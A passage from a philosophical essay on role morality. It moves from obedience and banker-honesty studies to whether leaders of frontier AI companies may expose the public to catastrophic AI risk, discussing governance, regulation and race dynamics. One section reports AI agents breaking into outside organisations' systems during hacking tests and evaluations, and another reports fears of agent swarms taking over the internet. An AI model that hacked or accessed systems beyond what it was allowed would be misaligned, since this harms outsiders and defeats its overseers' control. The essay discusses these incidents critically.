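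Several items on this list resemble arguments that philosophers take seriously. A lawyer who says that she is "testing the evidence" gives her act a milder name, George's older colleague compares him with a more zealous chemist, and nearly everyone who defends an institution says it serves a worthy purpose. Bandura's theory explains why such thoughts are comforting, but it doesn't show which of them are true. For example, a firefighter who breaks down a stranger's door correctly tells himself that doing so serves a worthy purpose.

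In *The Role of Moral Disengagement in the Execution Process*, Osofsky, Bandura and Zimbardo (2005) looked for the eight mechanisms of moral disengagement among staff at penitentiaries in three Southern US states. They compared the teams that carry out executions, the support teams that comfort the prisoner and the victims' families, and guards not involved in executions. The executioners gave the most moral, social and economic justifications for the death penalty, were the most inclined to disown personal responsibility, and dehumanised the condemned the most. The support teams rejected such thinking even more than the uninvolved guards did.

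This fits the idea that people adjust their views to suit what their job requires. But the study compared people already in these jobs and didn't measure their views beforehand. Someone who thinks executions are just will be more willing to join an execution team, and a sympathetic person may prefer to comfort families. These choices can explain much of the difference in support for the death penalty. They explain less naturally why the executioners disowned responsibility, since someone proud to carry out just sentences would have no need to.

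Even when these ways of thinking are available, they may not work very well. In *It's Not Gonna Leave Any Scars*, Chiappetta and Johnson (2021) examined three earlier works on execution teams and found that the routines meant to protect officers from stress only partly succeed. Sanson's diary, if genuine, is consistent with this finding.

### Orders and the sense of having acted

The neuroscientist Emilie Caspar has tried to measure what following an order feels like without asking people directly. *The obedient mind and the volitional brain* (2021) defines the sense of agency as the feeling that our actions and their consequences are our own doing. When people act voluntarily, they tend to underestimate the time between an action and its result. Caspar's method uses this illusion as a measure, with a weaker illusion suggesting a weaker sense of agency.

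In experiments that Caspar and colleagues published in 2016, volunteers could hurt each other for small sums of money, sometimes by choice and sometimes on the experimenter's orders. They showed less sense of agency when they followed orders. In *Only giving orders* (2018), Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard had volunteers take turns as a commander, an agent who delivered real, painful shocks, and a victim. The agents again showed less sense of agency when they followed orders than when they chose freely. The commanders' sense of agency also fell when they gave orders.

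The agent and the commander both felt less involved, although the victim got the same shock. The sense of authorship the agent lost did not pass to the commander, so that feeling is not a reliable guide to responsibility. A soldier and his general could likewise each feel that a killing was mostly someone else's doing.

These experiments avoid one weakness of Milgram's, since the participants had no reason to doubt that the shocks were real. But a small change in how long an interval seems is weak evidence of a change in moral judgment. Someone might feel less like the author of an act and still be certain that it is wrong. Armies also don't want soldiers to stop judging altogether. *The effect of military training on the sense of agency* notes that soldiers have a professional legal duty to follow orders and also a duty to disobey illegal ones.

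### Bankers and coins

Cohn, Fehr and Maréchal (2014), in *Business culture and dishonesty in the banking industry*, tried to separate the effect of a role from the kind of people who choose it. They asked 128 employees of a large international bank to toss a coin ten times in private and report the results online. Each winning toss was worth about $20, but participants were paid only if they did at least as well as a randomly chosen person from a pilot study. Beforehand, 61 answered questions about their job, and the other 67 about things like how much television they watched. Because participants were assigned to these groups at random, any difference between the groups shouldn't reflect who goes into banking.

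Honest people should win about half their coin tosses. The bankers who had answered the television questions reported winning 51.6 per cent, and those who had thought about their job reported 58.2 per cent. Cohn and his colleagues estimated that about a quarter of the second group had cheated. They repeated the experiment with 133 employees from other industries and with 222 students. Employees who thought about their work did not cheat significantly more than other employees, and students who answered questions about banking did not cheat significantly more than other students.

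Collins (2022), in *Bankers are more honest than the rest of us*, took the full figures for those groups from the supplementary material:

| | Wins reported after neutral questions | Wins reported after questions about work or banking |
|---|---|---|
| Bankers | 51.6% | 58.2% |
| Employees in other industries | 59.8% | 55.8% |
| Students | 57.9% | 56.4% |

Bankers who had been thinking about their jobs cheated roughly as much as everyone else, and the only honest group was the bankers who had been thinking about television. One could just as well conclude that bankers are unusually honest people whose work makes them no more honest than others. Collins doesn't believe that either, and thinks the differences are noise.

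*Heterogeneity in banker culture and its influence on dishonesty* (Rahwan, Yoeli and Fasolo, 2019) reports nearly the same experiment with 620 bankers in the Asia Pacific region and 148 in the Middle East. There was some cheating, but thinking about work didn't significantly increase it in either place. The sample was six times as large as the original study's, so this result deserves more weight.

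This evidence isn't decisive, though. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Bankers Are Better Than Their Reputation* (2019) says the researchers approached 27 financial institutions, 14 of them investment banks, and only two commercial banks agreed to take part. A bank that worries about its culture has good reason to refuse. About 30 per cent of the Asia Pacific bankers said they knew of similar research, although the questions about their jobs made no significant difference among those who didn't know of any. In the Middle East, the questions may not have brought banking to mind at all. The researchers checked this with word puzzles, but many bankers there completed "_ _oker" as "cooker", a local word for a stove, instead of "broker".

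Mota and Morrison cite the original study as evidence that people in finance generally behave differently at work and at home. The study can't support so broad a claim, and its own conclusions were more cautious. According to a University of Zurich summary, it doesn't show that the banking industry in general has a dishonest culture. The task also tells us little about harm to outsiders, since a banker who lies about a coin toss costs a research team $20.

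Studies of other professions don't show a consistent pattern. In *Advertising Primed*, Schauster, Ferrucci and colleagues found that reminding 134 American advertising practitioners of their profession had no significant overall effect on their moral reasoning. *The Truth-Telling of Truth-Seekers* reports coin-tossing experiments with more than 1,300 scientists. In the first, fewer exaggerated their wins when they were thinking about being scientists, but a second, worldwide experiment gave mixed results. So a role whose norms include telling the truth may sometimes make people more honest. Researchers have since registered a field experiment in Chinese banks, *Professional Identity, Competition, and Unethical Behavior* (2026), which may provide better evidence than these studies.

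### What a feeling of permission is worth

A psychological explanation of wrongdoing can sound like an excuse, and sometimes it is one. Most people who read about Milgram's experiment think they would have stopped early, and most are probably wrong, so they should be slower to condemn the 26 men who obeyed to the end. But 14 men in the same position refused, and the others could have left and kept their $4.50 fee. Their fear of making a scene is a much weaker excuse than a conscript's fear of a firing squad. *Shock Treatment* quotes Tony Lagouranis, a former interrogator whose therapist offered him Milgram's theory to relieve his guilt. He wrote that she made it sound as if people under orders had no choice, "and I knew that was wrong."

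This research gives some reason to distrust a person's feeling that their role permits harm, whether or not it excuses anyone. Suppose an executioner feels equally calm about hanging a murderer and hanging an innocent man, because his routine is the same. We then can't infer from his calm which of them he may hang. A lawyer who has discredited witnesses for twenty years and no longer minds may likewise just be used to it. It is harder to say how much distrust is appropriate. The evidence is strong that people in subordinate positions go along with harm, fairly good that orders weaken the sense of agency, and poor that merely thinking about one's profession corrupts people.

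A belief can have a disreputable cause and still be true. Medical students get used to cutting into bodies, partly by learning not to think about the person on the table. A surgeon's lack of qualms is no evidence that she may operate, but she may, because her patient needs the operation and has agreed to it. Similarly, Milgram's obedience experiments provide no evidence about whether innocent defendants would be less safe if lawyers went easy on honest witnesses in cross-examination. Someone who thinks that no role can permit harm would have to answer the arguments for such permissions, not just explain why people like them.

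The same suspicion applies to reluctance to cause harm. If people mind hurting someone more when he sits beside them, a lawyer's pity for the witness in front of her could be as poor a guide as her indifference to a supplier she has never met. Monroe Freedman couldn't bring himself to keep attacking truthful rape complainants, though he believed it was a lawyer's duty. Neither his revulsion nor another lawyer's ease would prove whether he was right about the duty.

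A role-holder may still know much that others don't. A defence lawyer can predict better than most people how a jury will react to a question, and a judge should listen to her about that. But her experience gives her no special authority on whether the witness has to endure the question, and she has an interest in the answer. Mota and Morrison suggest that people work out what their roles require with the help of a community that includes some who don't hold the role. This seems sensible if those outsiders include people the role might harm.

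In an example from Applbaum, a doctor examined a car accident victim for an insurance company. The doctor found that the man had a life-threatening condition but didn't tell him, because he felt that his role as the company's expert justified keeping quiet. Another insurance doctor might well have agreed with him, so he would have learned more by asking someone who might one day be the patient.

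## Whether heading a frontier AI company is a role that can carry permissions

In October 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, filed a prospectus for selling shares to the public. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) quotes the company's warning that "sufficiently advanced AI systems could pose catastrophic or existential risks to society" unless companies develop them responsibly, and that there is "no assurance" that Anthropic's efforts to reduce these risks will succeed. Investors who read this can decide not to buy shares, but if the warning is right, people who have never owned a share or used an AI system face the same danger without being able to refuse it.

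The head of a frontier AI company directs thousands of people to build something that could be catastrophic for strangers, and he might say that his position permits him to expose them to that risk. People impose small risks on each other all the time, and nobody needs special permission to drive past a school. If the risk from AI were that small, he wouldn't need it either. To test his claim, we can compare him with a rich hobbyist who builds the same system in a barn, with the same skill and good intentions. If the risk is serious, most people would want the hobbyist to stop until somebody had checked what he was doing. So the claim depends on what the head of a company has that the hobbyist lacks.

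### What surrounds the other roles

People in other roles can often justify what they do partly by pointing to someone else who acts as a check on them. A prosecutor answers the defence lawyer, and Parliament could overrule Linda Keen, the Canadian nuclear regulator.

| | Defence lawyer | Soldier | Nuclear regulator | Ordinary executive | Head of a frontier AI company |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry conditions | Exams and a licence | Enlistment and training | Public appointment | A board's choice | A board's choice, or founding the company |
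| Code that others enforce | Bar rules, court orders | Military law, laws of war | Statute | General law | General law, and some new AI laws |
| Opposing party | Prosecutor | Enemy army | None, though operators can object | Rival firms | Rival firms |
| Tribunal | Judge and jury | Military courts, but none to judge the war | Courts and Parliament | Courts, usually after the harm | Courts, usually after the harm |
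| Public mandate | A part in the trial | Orders from a state | Nuclear safety | None | None |
| Can change the rules of the role | No | No | No | Company rules, within limits | Company rules, sometimes with few limits |

These features aren't enough to create a permission. The German soldier in Poland had training, military law and a state's orders, and he still wronged the man he shot. Not every role needs these features, either. The head of an AI company may take customers from his rivals without a public mandate, just as the new baker may. But an AI catastrophe would be more like the solvent in the river, though it is less certain and would harm many more people.

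Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, compared AI development with medicine and found that it wasn't a formal profession. Developers had no licensing scheme, no legal duty to put the public first, and no equivalent of a patient whose interests came before the company's. The law has changed since then, but running an AI company still doesn't require a licence. Hospital executives don't need a medical licence either, as a defender could fairly point out, but the doctors who work for them do, and a doctor who refuses a dangerous order can appeal to a long-established professional code. Mittelstadt thought that an AI developer who put the public first would often face serious personal consequences.

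Competition between AI companies differs from a trial, in which the prosecutor and the defence lawyer want opposite outcomes. Two rival AI companies both want to build a more powerful system. Each may point out the other's carelessness, but neither has much reason to argue that both should stop. Nobody in the competition has the job of speaking for people who would rather not run the risk at all, and if both companies take risks, the risks add up.

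### Who can change the rules

A lawyer can't rewrite the rules on cross-examination the night before a trial. Her profession can change them, as the ABA did, but she would have to persuade many people who don't share her interest in the case. The head of an AI company may need to persuade far fewer people to change the rules of that role.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes who controls the company. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so it must balance its stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body, generally elects a majority of the directors. The seven co-founders together get 50.1 per cent of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining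 directors.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, can't simply do as he likes. Each founder has one vote on how to use their joint 50.1 per cent, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Anthropic's trust can't dismiss him directly, but it can replace most of the directors, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* However, the commentator thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as allowing the founders to overrule the trust if they have the employees' support. Amodei's sister Daniela, the company's president, will sit on the board's nominating and governance committee, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026). Amodei is under more restraint than many founders accept, but much of it depends on people who work with him.

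Anthropic's structure also does little to justify risks to outsiders. Anthropic says in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that its legal form gives the board "legal latitude" to weigh other interests against profit. Directors can use this to answer a shareholder who complains that they sacrificed profit for safety. It permits them to do less harm than shareholders might like, but it doesn't answer anyone who complains that they did too much. Under Delaware's statute on public benefit corporations, directors owe no duty to a person merely because the company's conduct affects her interests. The trust doesn't create such a duty either. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, describes it as a "purpose trust", which trustees manage to achieve a purpose rather than to benefit particular people. So Anthropic's directors must take outsiders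 into account, but an outsider they ignore has no legal complaint of her own under these arrangements.

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, reorganised in October 2025 so that a nonprofit foundation appoints the directors of its business, which is also a public benefit corporation. Under terms it agreed with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, those directors must consider only the company's mission when they decide about safety and security. On paper, this is stricter than the usual duty to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and its stated public benefit. But the attorneys general were supervising a charity's change of structure, and they didn't decide how much danger OpenAI could create for the public.

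If the rules of the position are too lax, its holder may have a duty to change them. The philosopher Stephanie Collins argues in *Role Obligations to Alter Role Obligations* that this duty can come from the role itself. In her view, what a role really requires depends on how the organisation's fundamental purpose applies to the role-holder's situation. A purpose is fundamental if the organisation couldn't lose it without becoming a different organisation. When demands from managers or colleagues conflict with what the role really requires, the role-holder should use the position to challenge those demands. For example, a bank exists to provide satisfactory financial services, so an adviser whose managers want her to push risky investments should object, and in extreme cases perhaps go public.

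The head of an AI company has many ways to object, whereas the adviser may have few. Collins also thinks that people in large organisations often have good reason to do as they are told, because they can't know what everyone else is doing and can reasonably trust the system. This reason is much weaker for the person at the top, who knows more about the system than almost anyone. She notes that shareholders can usually remove even him, but Anthropic's public shareholders can't. If the company's rules allow a risk that its purpose can't justify, he can hardly defend taking that risk by citing the rules.

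It isn't always clear what a company's purpose is, and Collins doesn't think leaders can settle it by announcing one. Willison (2026) found that Anthropic's 2021 certificate referred to the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", and that later versions referred to humanity's long-term benefit. The change was mild, and Anthropic remained the same company. A sceptic might say that it would also remain the same company if it dropped humanity from its stated purpose, but not if it gave up AI, so its real purpose is building AI.

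Collins considers a similar worry about firms that exist only to make money. She answers that a profit motive gives employees good reason to obey only when a wider system prohibits violations of basic rights. She also thinks a company that can respect moral limits must do so even when the law doesn't require it. Either answer could apply to a company whose real purpose was to build AI, but each gives the company's head more duties and no permission to endanger outsiders.

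### Authorized or merely not forbidden

Public officials authorize a risk when someone brings it to them, they have the power to refuse it, and they agree to it. Canada's Parliament did this when it let the Chalk River reactor restart. If no official had to decide, the risk is merely not forbidden. This difference matters to an executive who wants to say that someone else has already considered the people he endangers.

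The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is the closest thing to official approval in the United States. President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes its four layers. Each company is to monitor its models for dangerous abilities, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor, and appoint an independent board committee to oversee these measures. The government neither appoints the auditors nor sets the tests. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that the accord creates no new legal requirements, although Trump called it "morally binding".

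According to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the signatories declared that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". That leaves the judgment with the companies, which weakens a possible defence that the president accepted the risk on the public's behalf by signing the accord. Keen could leave the isotopes to Parliament because Parliament was considering them. But if an AI executive leaves the public's safety to the government while the government has left it to him, each can say that the other is looking after it.

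The federal government reviews some advanced models, but only if companies volunteer them. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported in August that officials had finished a framework for these reviews and wouldn't say whether they would publish it. The next month, campaigners asked officials to publish it in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). The reviews may be excellent, but people can't tell whether officials have weighed a danger to them if they can't read what the officials look for.

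Congress may do more. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists bills that range from mandatory audits to a ban on releasing superintelligence. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend work on a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), the act would cover only developers who train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, and one of its two authors now wants it to leave stricter state laws in force. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that she was still revising the bill as Democrats prepared to take control of both houses.

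Even if the FRONTIER Act passes, a company won't be able to treat the Secretary's silence as approval. Keen could keep a reactor shut until its operators met a safety standard, but under the bill, development could continue unless the Secretary found that a catastrophe was imminent. The Secretary might stay silent because he judged the risk acceptable, or because he didn't know enough to act.

California, Illinois and New York have their own AI laws. California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Legislators can get the information they need through such duties, but a company's publishing its plan doesn't mean the state has agreed to the remaining risks.

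The European Union goes further. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Companies with the most capable models must assess and reduce what the Act calls systemic risks, and the Commission can fine them or have them withdraw a model. They must notify the Commission about such a model but don't need approval to release it. So European law forbids some ways of taking the risk without authorizing the rest.

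None of these measures gives everyone at risk a say. The AI Act refers to systemic risks "at Union level", and the American bills were written by people who answer to American voters. A farmer in Kenya may well benefit if these rules make a model safer. But she is in the same position as the border guard shot by a foreign democracy's soldier, because nobody who made the rules had to answer to her.

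### When agents reach other people's systems

These companies' products have already intruded on outsiders. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking abilities. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that about 700 agents joined the attack. Later that month, according to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations. The outsiders weren't all technology firms, since AI companies' agents also reached the Australian Medicare portal that year.

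An executive who blames a breach on an evaluation that was set up wrongly is offering an excuse. They accept that the breach shouldn't have happened and explain it by a mistake. To claim a permission, they would have to say that developers must test dangerous systems and that strangers must put up with an occasional break-in. OpenAI and Anthropic would find that hard to say now, because both undertook in the accord to ensure that their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".

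The excuse may be good the first time, but it gets weaker with each repetition, because a company that knows its tests can go wrong has had a chance to prepare, unlike Charles Phillips, who had fifteen minutes' warning. The technical report OpenAI published in August on the Hugging Face attack is valuable, but explaining how a break-in happened is different from apologising for it or paying for the damage.

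Crowell & Moring mentions two bills, the AI Agent Accountability Act and the CLAIM Act, that would let people hold the developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking. The bills would give outsiders their own legal claim, which a director's duty to balance interests doesn't give them. Liability works well for a hacked company, which can add up its losses and sue. It would be much less useful after the kind of catastrophe that Anthropic's prospectus describes, because there might be nobody left to bring a case.

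### A lawful office in a democracy

The strongest argument for such a permission is that the head of an AI company holds a lawful office in a legitimate democracy with a market economy. Legislators know about the danger, because companies have announced it and members of Congress have proposed measures ranging from audits to a ban. They could stop the work but so far haven't. Voters can put pressure on them, and Crowell & Moring cites an exit poll in which 56 per cent said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. People disagree about how much risk is worth taking, and democracies have procedures for settling such disagreements. On this view, anyone who objects to the risk should complain to the legislature, and the executive may continue until the legislature tells him to stop.

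This is a good argument about what other people may do to him. Failing to persuade Congress doesn't entitle critics to burn down a data centre. But the argument doesn't show that he wrongs nobody, just as the tobacco lobbyist's rights don't show that the lobbyist wrongs nobody.

The legality of frontier AI development also doesn't yet reflect a decision to allow it, because bills are still pending and the companies hold many of the facts that legislators would need. By contrast, Americans banned alcohol, lived with the ban for more than a decade and then repealed it, so a brewer can fairly say that the country has considered the harm drinking does. An AI executive who wanted to rely on the legislature's judgment would have to give it the facts it needs and let it reach a decision. He couldn't cite the lack of a decision as permission if he had lobbied to prevent one.

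The head of a frontier AI company would have a much stronger claim to a permission if a public body with full access to the company's tests had to approve each more dangerous system, after hearing from someone whose job was to argue against it. The head could then say who had considered the people at risk and what that body had concluded. This would still leave out people in other countries, unless they had agreed to be bound by that body or had a share in running it.

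As things stand, the hobbyist in his barn could make the same argument as the executive. He lives in the same democracy, and we can suppose he files every report the law requires. If the legislature's failure to stop the executive were enough to permit the risk, it would permit the hobbyist to take it too, so the permission wouldn't come from heading a company. It would also permit a paint factory to dump solvent in a river before any law prohibited it.

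## The reasons AI company leaders give for putting the public at risk

The heads of frontier AI companies say that less careful people would otherwise build AI, that taking part lets them make it safer, and that it will do enormous good. Sometimes they add that governments are too slow to decide for them. They rarely claim that their position entitles them to endanger strangers. Any of the reasons they do give could be a good one, but it might be just as good for the hobbyist in his barn if he had the same computers and staff.

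### What they say about the danger

In May 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside the risks of pandemics and nuclear war. In March 2024 Elon Musk, whose company makes the Grok models, put the chance that AI will end humanity at about 10 or 20 per cent. Amodei told an Axios event in September 2025 that there was a 25 per cent chance of things going "really, really badly", which could include disasters short of extinction.

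According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Amodei warned in January of a "real danger" that superhuman AI would damage civilisation unless people acted quickly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) worried that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents as badly behaved as the ones that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

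The philosopher Joe Carlsmith joined Anthropic in November 2025 to help design the character of its Claude models. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he gives AI a "double-digit" probability of destroying humanity's entire future, and he thinks Anthropic itself has a serious chance of playing an important part in that.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) objects to treating the risk as a roll of "grim cosmic dice". He says it depends on how people build and govern AI, and that the right choices can make it very small. He is right that the risk isn't fixed. The danger a driver poses to pedestrians also depends on how he drives, but they still want to know how fast he is going now. Even a risk far below any of these estimates would need a justification, because a 1 per cent chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 80 million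 expected deaths.

### Less careful rivals

Amodei's main reason for going ahead is that others will build powerful AI if Anthropic doesn't. In September he wrote that holding back might just place AI "in the hands of authoritarian powers", and in November he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". George's older colleague made the same argument about the weapons laboratory when he said that whoever took the job instead of George would do more harm.

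The argument that a reckless rival would otherwise take the lead can justify less when a company is already ahead. If the two are level, pausing may let the rival take the lead. A company that is six months ahead can pause for five months without losing its lead. Anthropic's policy partly reflects this. In February 2026, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the company dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors.

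Anthropic has also given up some of its lead. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the blog Tech Trenches, quotes Amodei as saying in October that the company had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". OpenAI paused training of its most capable model for about two weeks in August, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*, and the Associated Press reported another pause in September. Both companies remained competitive, which suggests that developers can at least pause briefly without falling too far behind.

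In November Amodei announced a longer list of measures. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January. The company will also wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it in research to make later models more capable. Amodei thinks the law should require every frontier company to wait 60 to 90 days.

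Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thinks the 14 days hardly deserve comment. If six more generations of models remain before Anthropic can no longer stop its AI from taking control, waiting 14 days each time would give humanity 84 extra days. He thinks anyone on track to destroy the world should take any chance to delay it, whatever competitors do. He wants Anthropic and OpenAI to stop unilaterally.

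Six waits of 60 days would take almost a year, which is probably longer than Anthropic's lead. So if Amodei is right about his rivals, he has a reason not to adopt the longer wait alone for every generation. Häggström's principle is hard to dispute when a company's own system would cause the catastrophe. It is less helpful if a rival would cause the same catastrophe on the same date, because stopping would not delay it. But Amodei can't use this argument to refuse a wait shorter than Anthropic's lead. Tech Trenches also points out that nobody outside Anthropic can check its calendar.

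### What one careful company does to the risk

A careful company might make its own system safer but also make everyone build faster. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that only the first extremely powerful system matters. If the careful company stays out, a rival will build that system with a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe. The careful company's system would have a 12 per cent chance. If the company enters, it is as likely as the rival to finish first, so the average risk falls to 16 per cent. But its entry also means the first system is built two years sooner, and each lost year of safety research raises the risk by a tenth. The overall risk is then 16 × 1.1 × 1.1 = 19.4 per cent, slightly lower than the 20 per cent if the company stays out.

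In general, entering lowers the risk only if

(*q* × *c* + (1 − *q*) × *r*) × (1 + *g*)ᵗ < *n*

where *q* is the chance that the careful company finishes first, *c* is the risk from its system, *r* is the risk from the rival's system once the company has entered, *g* is the proportional rise in risk for each lost year, *t* is the number of years lost, and *n* is the risk if the company stays out. In the table *n* is always 20 per cent.

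| Case | *q* | *c* | *r* | *t* | *g* | Risk if it enters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting numbers | 50% | 12% | 20% | 2 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Rival copies some safeguards | 50% | 12% | 18% | 2 | 10% | 18.2% |
| Company spends its lead on slowing down | 50% | 12% | 20% | 1 | 10% | 17.6% |
| Race speeds up more | 50% | 12% | 20% | 3 | 10% | 21.3% |
| Lost years matter more | 50% | 12% | 20% | 2 | 15% | 21.2% |
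| Company is less likely to finish first | 25% | 12% | 20% | 2 | 10% | 21.8% |
| Company is less careful than it believes | 50% | 14% | 20% | 2 | 10% | 20.6% |

As in George's case, small errors can reverse the answer, and the people best placed to estimate the numbers run the companies.

The illustration also assumes that only the first system to be finished matters. If both companies finish and their systems could fail independently, the chance that at least one causes a catastrophe is 1 − 0.88 × 0.80 = 29.6 per cent, even if the careful company's entry didn't speed up the race. Amodei thinks that well-built AI will be among the best defences against AI that others build carelessly. His argument depends heavily on this, because otherwise a careful company would add its own risk without reducing the risk from others.

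When the careful company's entry does lower the overall risk, the farmer in Kenya has some reason to be glad of it, given that the race is happening anyway. She still faces a 19.4 per cent risk, and would be much safer if both companies stopped. To tell her truthfully that it made her slightly safer, the company must keep doing the things that lower the risk, including using its lead for safety work.

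If the argument works, it favours whoever is most careful. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, has said that Amodei thinks he is the only one who can build AI safely. Amodei called this an "outrageous lie". To make the argument, he only has to believe that Anthropic is more careful than whoever would lead without it. Altman could believe the same about OpenAI, and the head of a Chinese laboratory could believe it about his own, but they can't all be right. If the hobbyist were more careful than any of them, the argument would favour him, even though he has no professional role.

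### Rivals who say they would slow down

The argument also gets weaker when rivals offer to slow down. On the day Amodei published his September essay, Altman wrote that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier". Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Hassabis said the essay pointed towards the right path. But Mark Zuckerberg, according to ETV Bharat, implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, though he mentioned that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety.

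Carlsmith had considered a related objection the year before. If the race resembles a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone does worse because nobody trusts the others to hold back, perhaps each company should follow the policy it wants all of them to follow, and stop. He answered that some competitors planned to keep going whatever anyone else did, so they couldn't be expected to stop if Anthropic did. That reply was reasonable in 2025, but it is less convincing when applied to competitors who now say publicly that they want to go slower, assuming they mean it.

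A company that cites its rivals' recklessness therefore owes the public a serious attempt to reach an agreement with them. Amodei says that some useful coordination is legally difficult and needs government support, because competition law restricts deals between rivals. Altman thinks the companies can begin without an exemption from that law. Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller AI company Cohere, calls the plan "a cartel by any other name". He has a commercial interest in saying so, but people outside the leading companies do have reason to worry about a private agreement among those companies. They have less reason to worry if the agreement only limits risk and a public authority can inspect it.

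An agreement among American companies wouldn't bind Chinese ones. Amodei wants any slowdown to preserve the American lead, partly by restricting sales of advanced chips to China, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the Chinese newspaper Global Times called this proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI development. Amodei also thinks China is too far behind for a slowdown to threaten the Western lead. If so, the threat from China is a reason to limit how long the leading companies slow down, but it isn't a reason against slowing down now.

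### Influence over safety

Amodei's next reason is that a successful company can make the whole industry safer. He calls this the "Race to the Top". Anthropic publishes its safety techniques so that others can adopt them, and competes for employees and customers by being responsible. When someone joins Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says after a few people do this, the other companies nearly always become more interested in the practice.

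There is some evidence for this. In September Anthropic promised to give independent evaluators the kind of access that employees have, and Altman said the same day that OpenAI would too. Competition to look responsible probably helped. But other people had influence too. In July employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other companies had signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", which said that society may need "the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece 2026). Alberto credits the resignation of an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, with bringing safety concerns into the mainstream before Amodei's essay appeared. So leaving a company can also influence safety. A company that stopped unilaterally and explained why might have more influence than any resignation, though probably only once.

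Amodei admits that leading the race, which gives Anthropic more influence, "also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz (2026) replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic is drawing its competitors into two races at once, one towards better safety practices and one towards superintelligence. He thinks even the best current practices are woefully inadequate, so he doesn't consider this a good trade. He also points out that, by Amodei's own account, the Race to the Top still works to some extent for a company that isn't in front.

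Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, had earlier interpreted Anthropic's prospectus to mean that the company's core business plan is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. In September Amodei had written that companies must pursue recursive self-improvement "very carefully, if at all". The two documents may be consistent, because Amodei distinguishes ordinary use of AI in research from "full" self-improvement without human understanding. But they show how influence over safety can come to depend on doing what worries him most.

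Suppose someone buys one of the ten paint factories on a river to persuade the other nine to treat their solvent. That is a good reason to buy the factory, but it doesn't justify dumping solvent from it. Amodei's case is harder because he may need to build dangerous models to study them and to make competitors listen. He therefore has to show that each dangerous step gives Anthropic enough influence to make people safer overall, not just that it keeps the company powerful.

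Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that the industry should regulate itself at all, and notes that Amodei called for a slowdown while his company was winning and preparing to sell shares. Huang similarly suggested that AI companies talk up security problems because they plan to sell security products. These suspicions are a good reason not to take the companies' word for how they use their influence, though they don't show that the danger is unreal or the influence useless. They would be just as strong if the company's head had a grander title. A rich investor, or a scientist with no job at the company, would be just as entitled to take part if doing so really made everyone safer.

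### Cures for most major diseases

In September Amodei wrote that AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years and greatly speed up economic growth. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Amodei survived an early cancer that would have been untreatable fifty years ago.

Unlike the argument about rivals, the argument from benefits might justify building AI even if nobody else could do it, provided the benefits were large enough and the risk small enough. Many of the people at risk also stand to gain. The Kenyan farmer might live longer because of a malaria drug that AI helps develop, whereas the family downstream gets nothing from the solvent.

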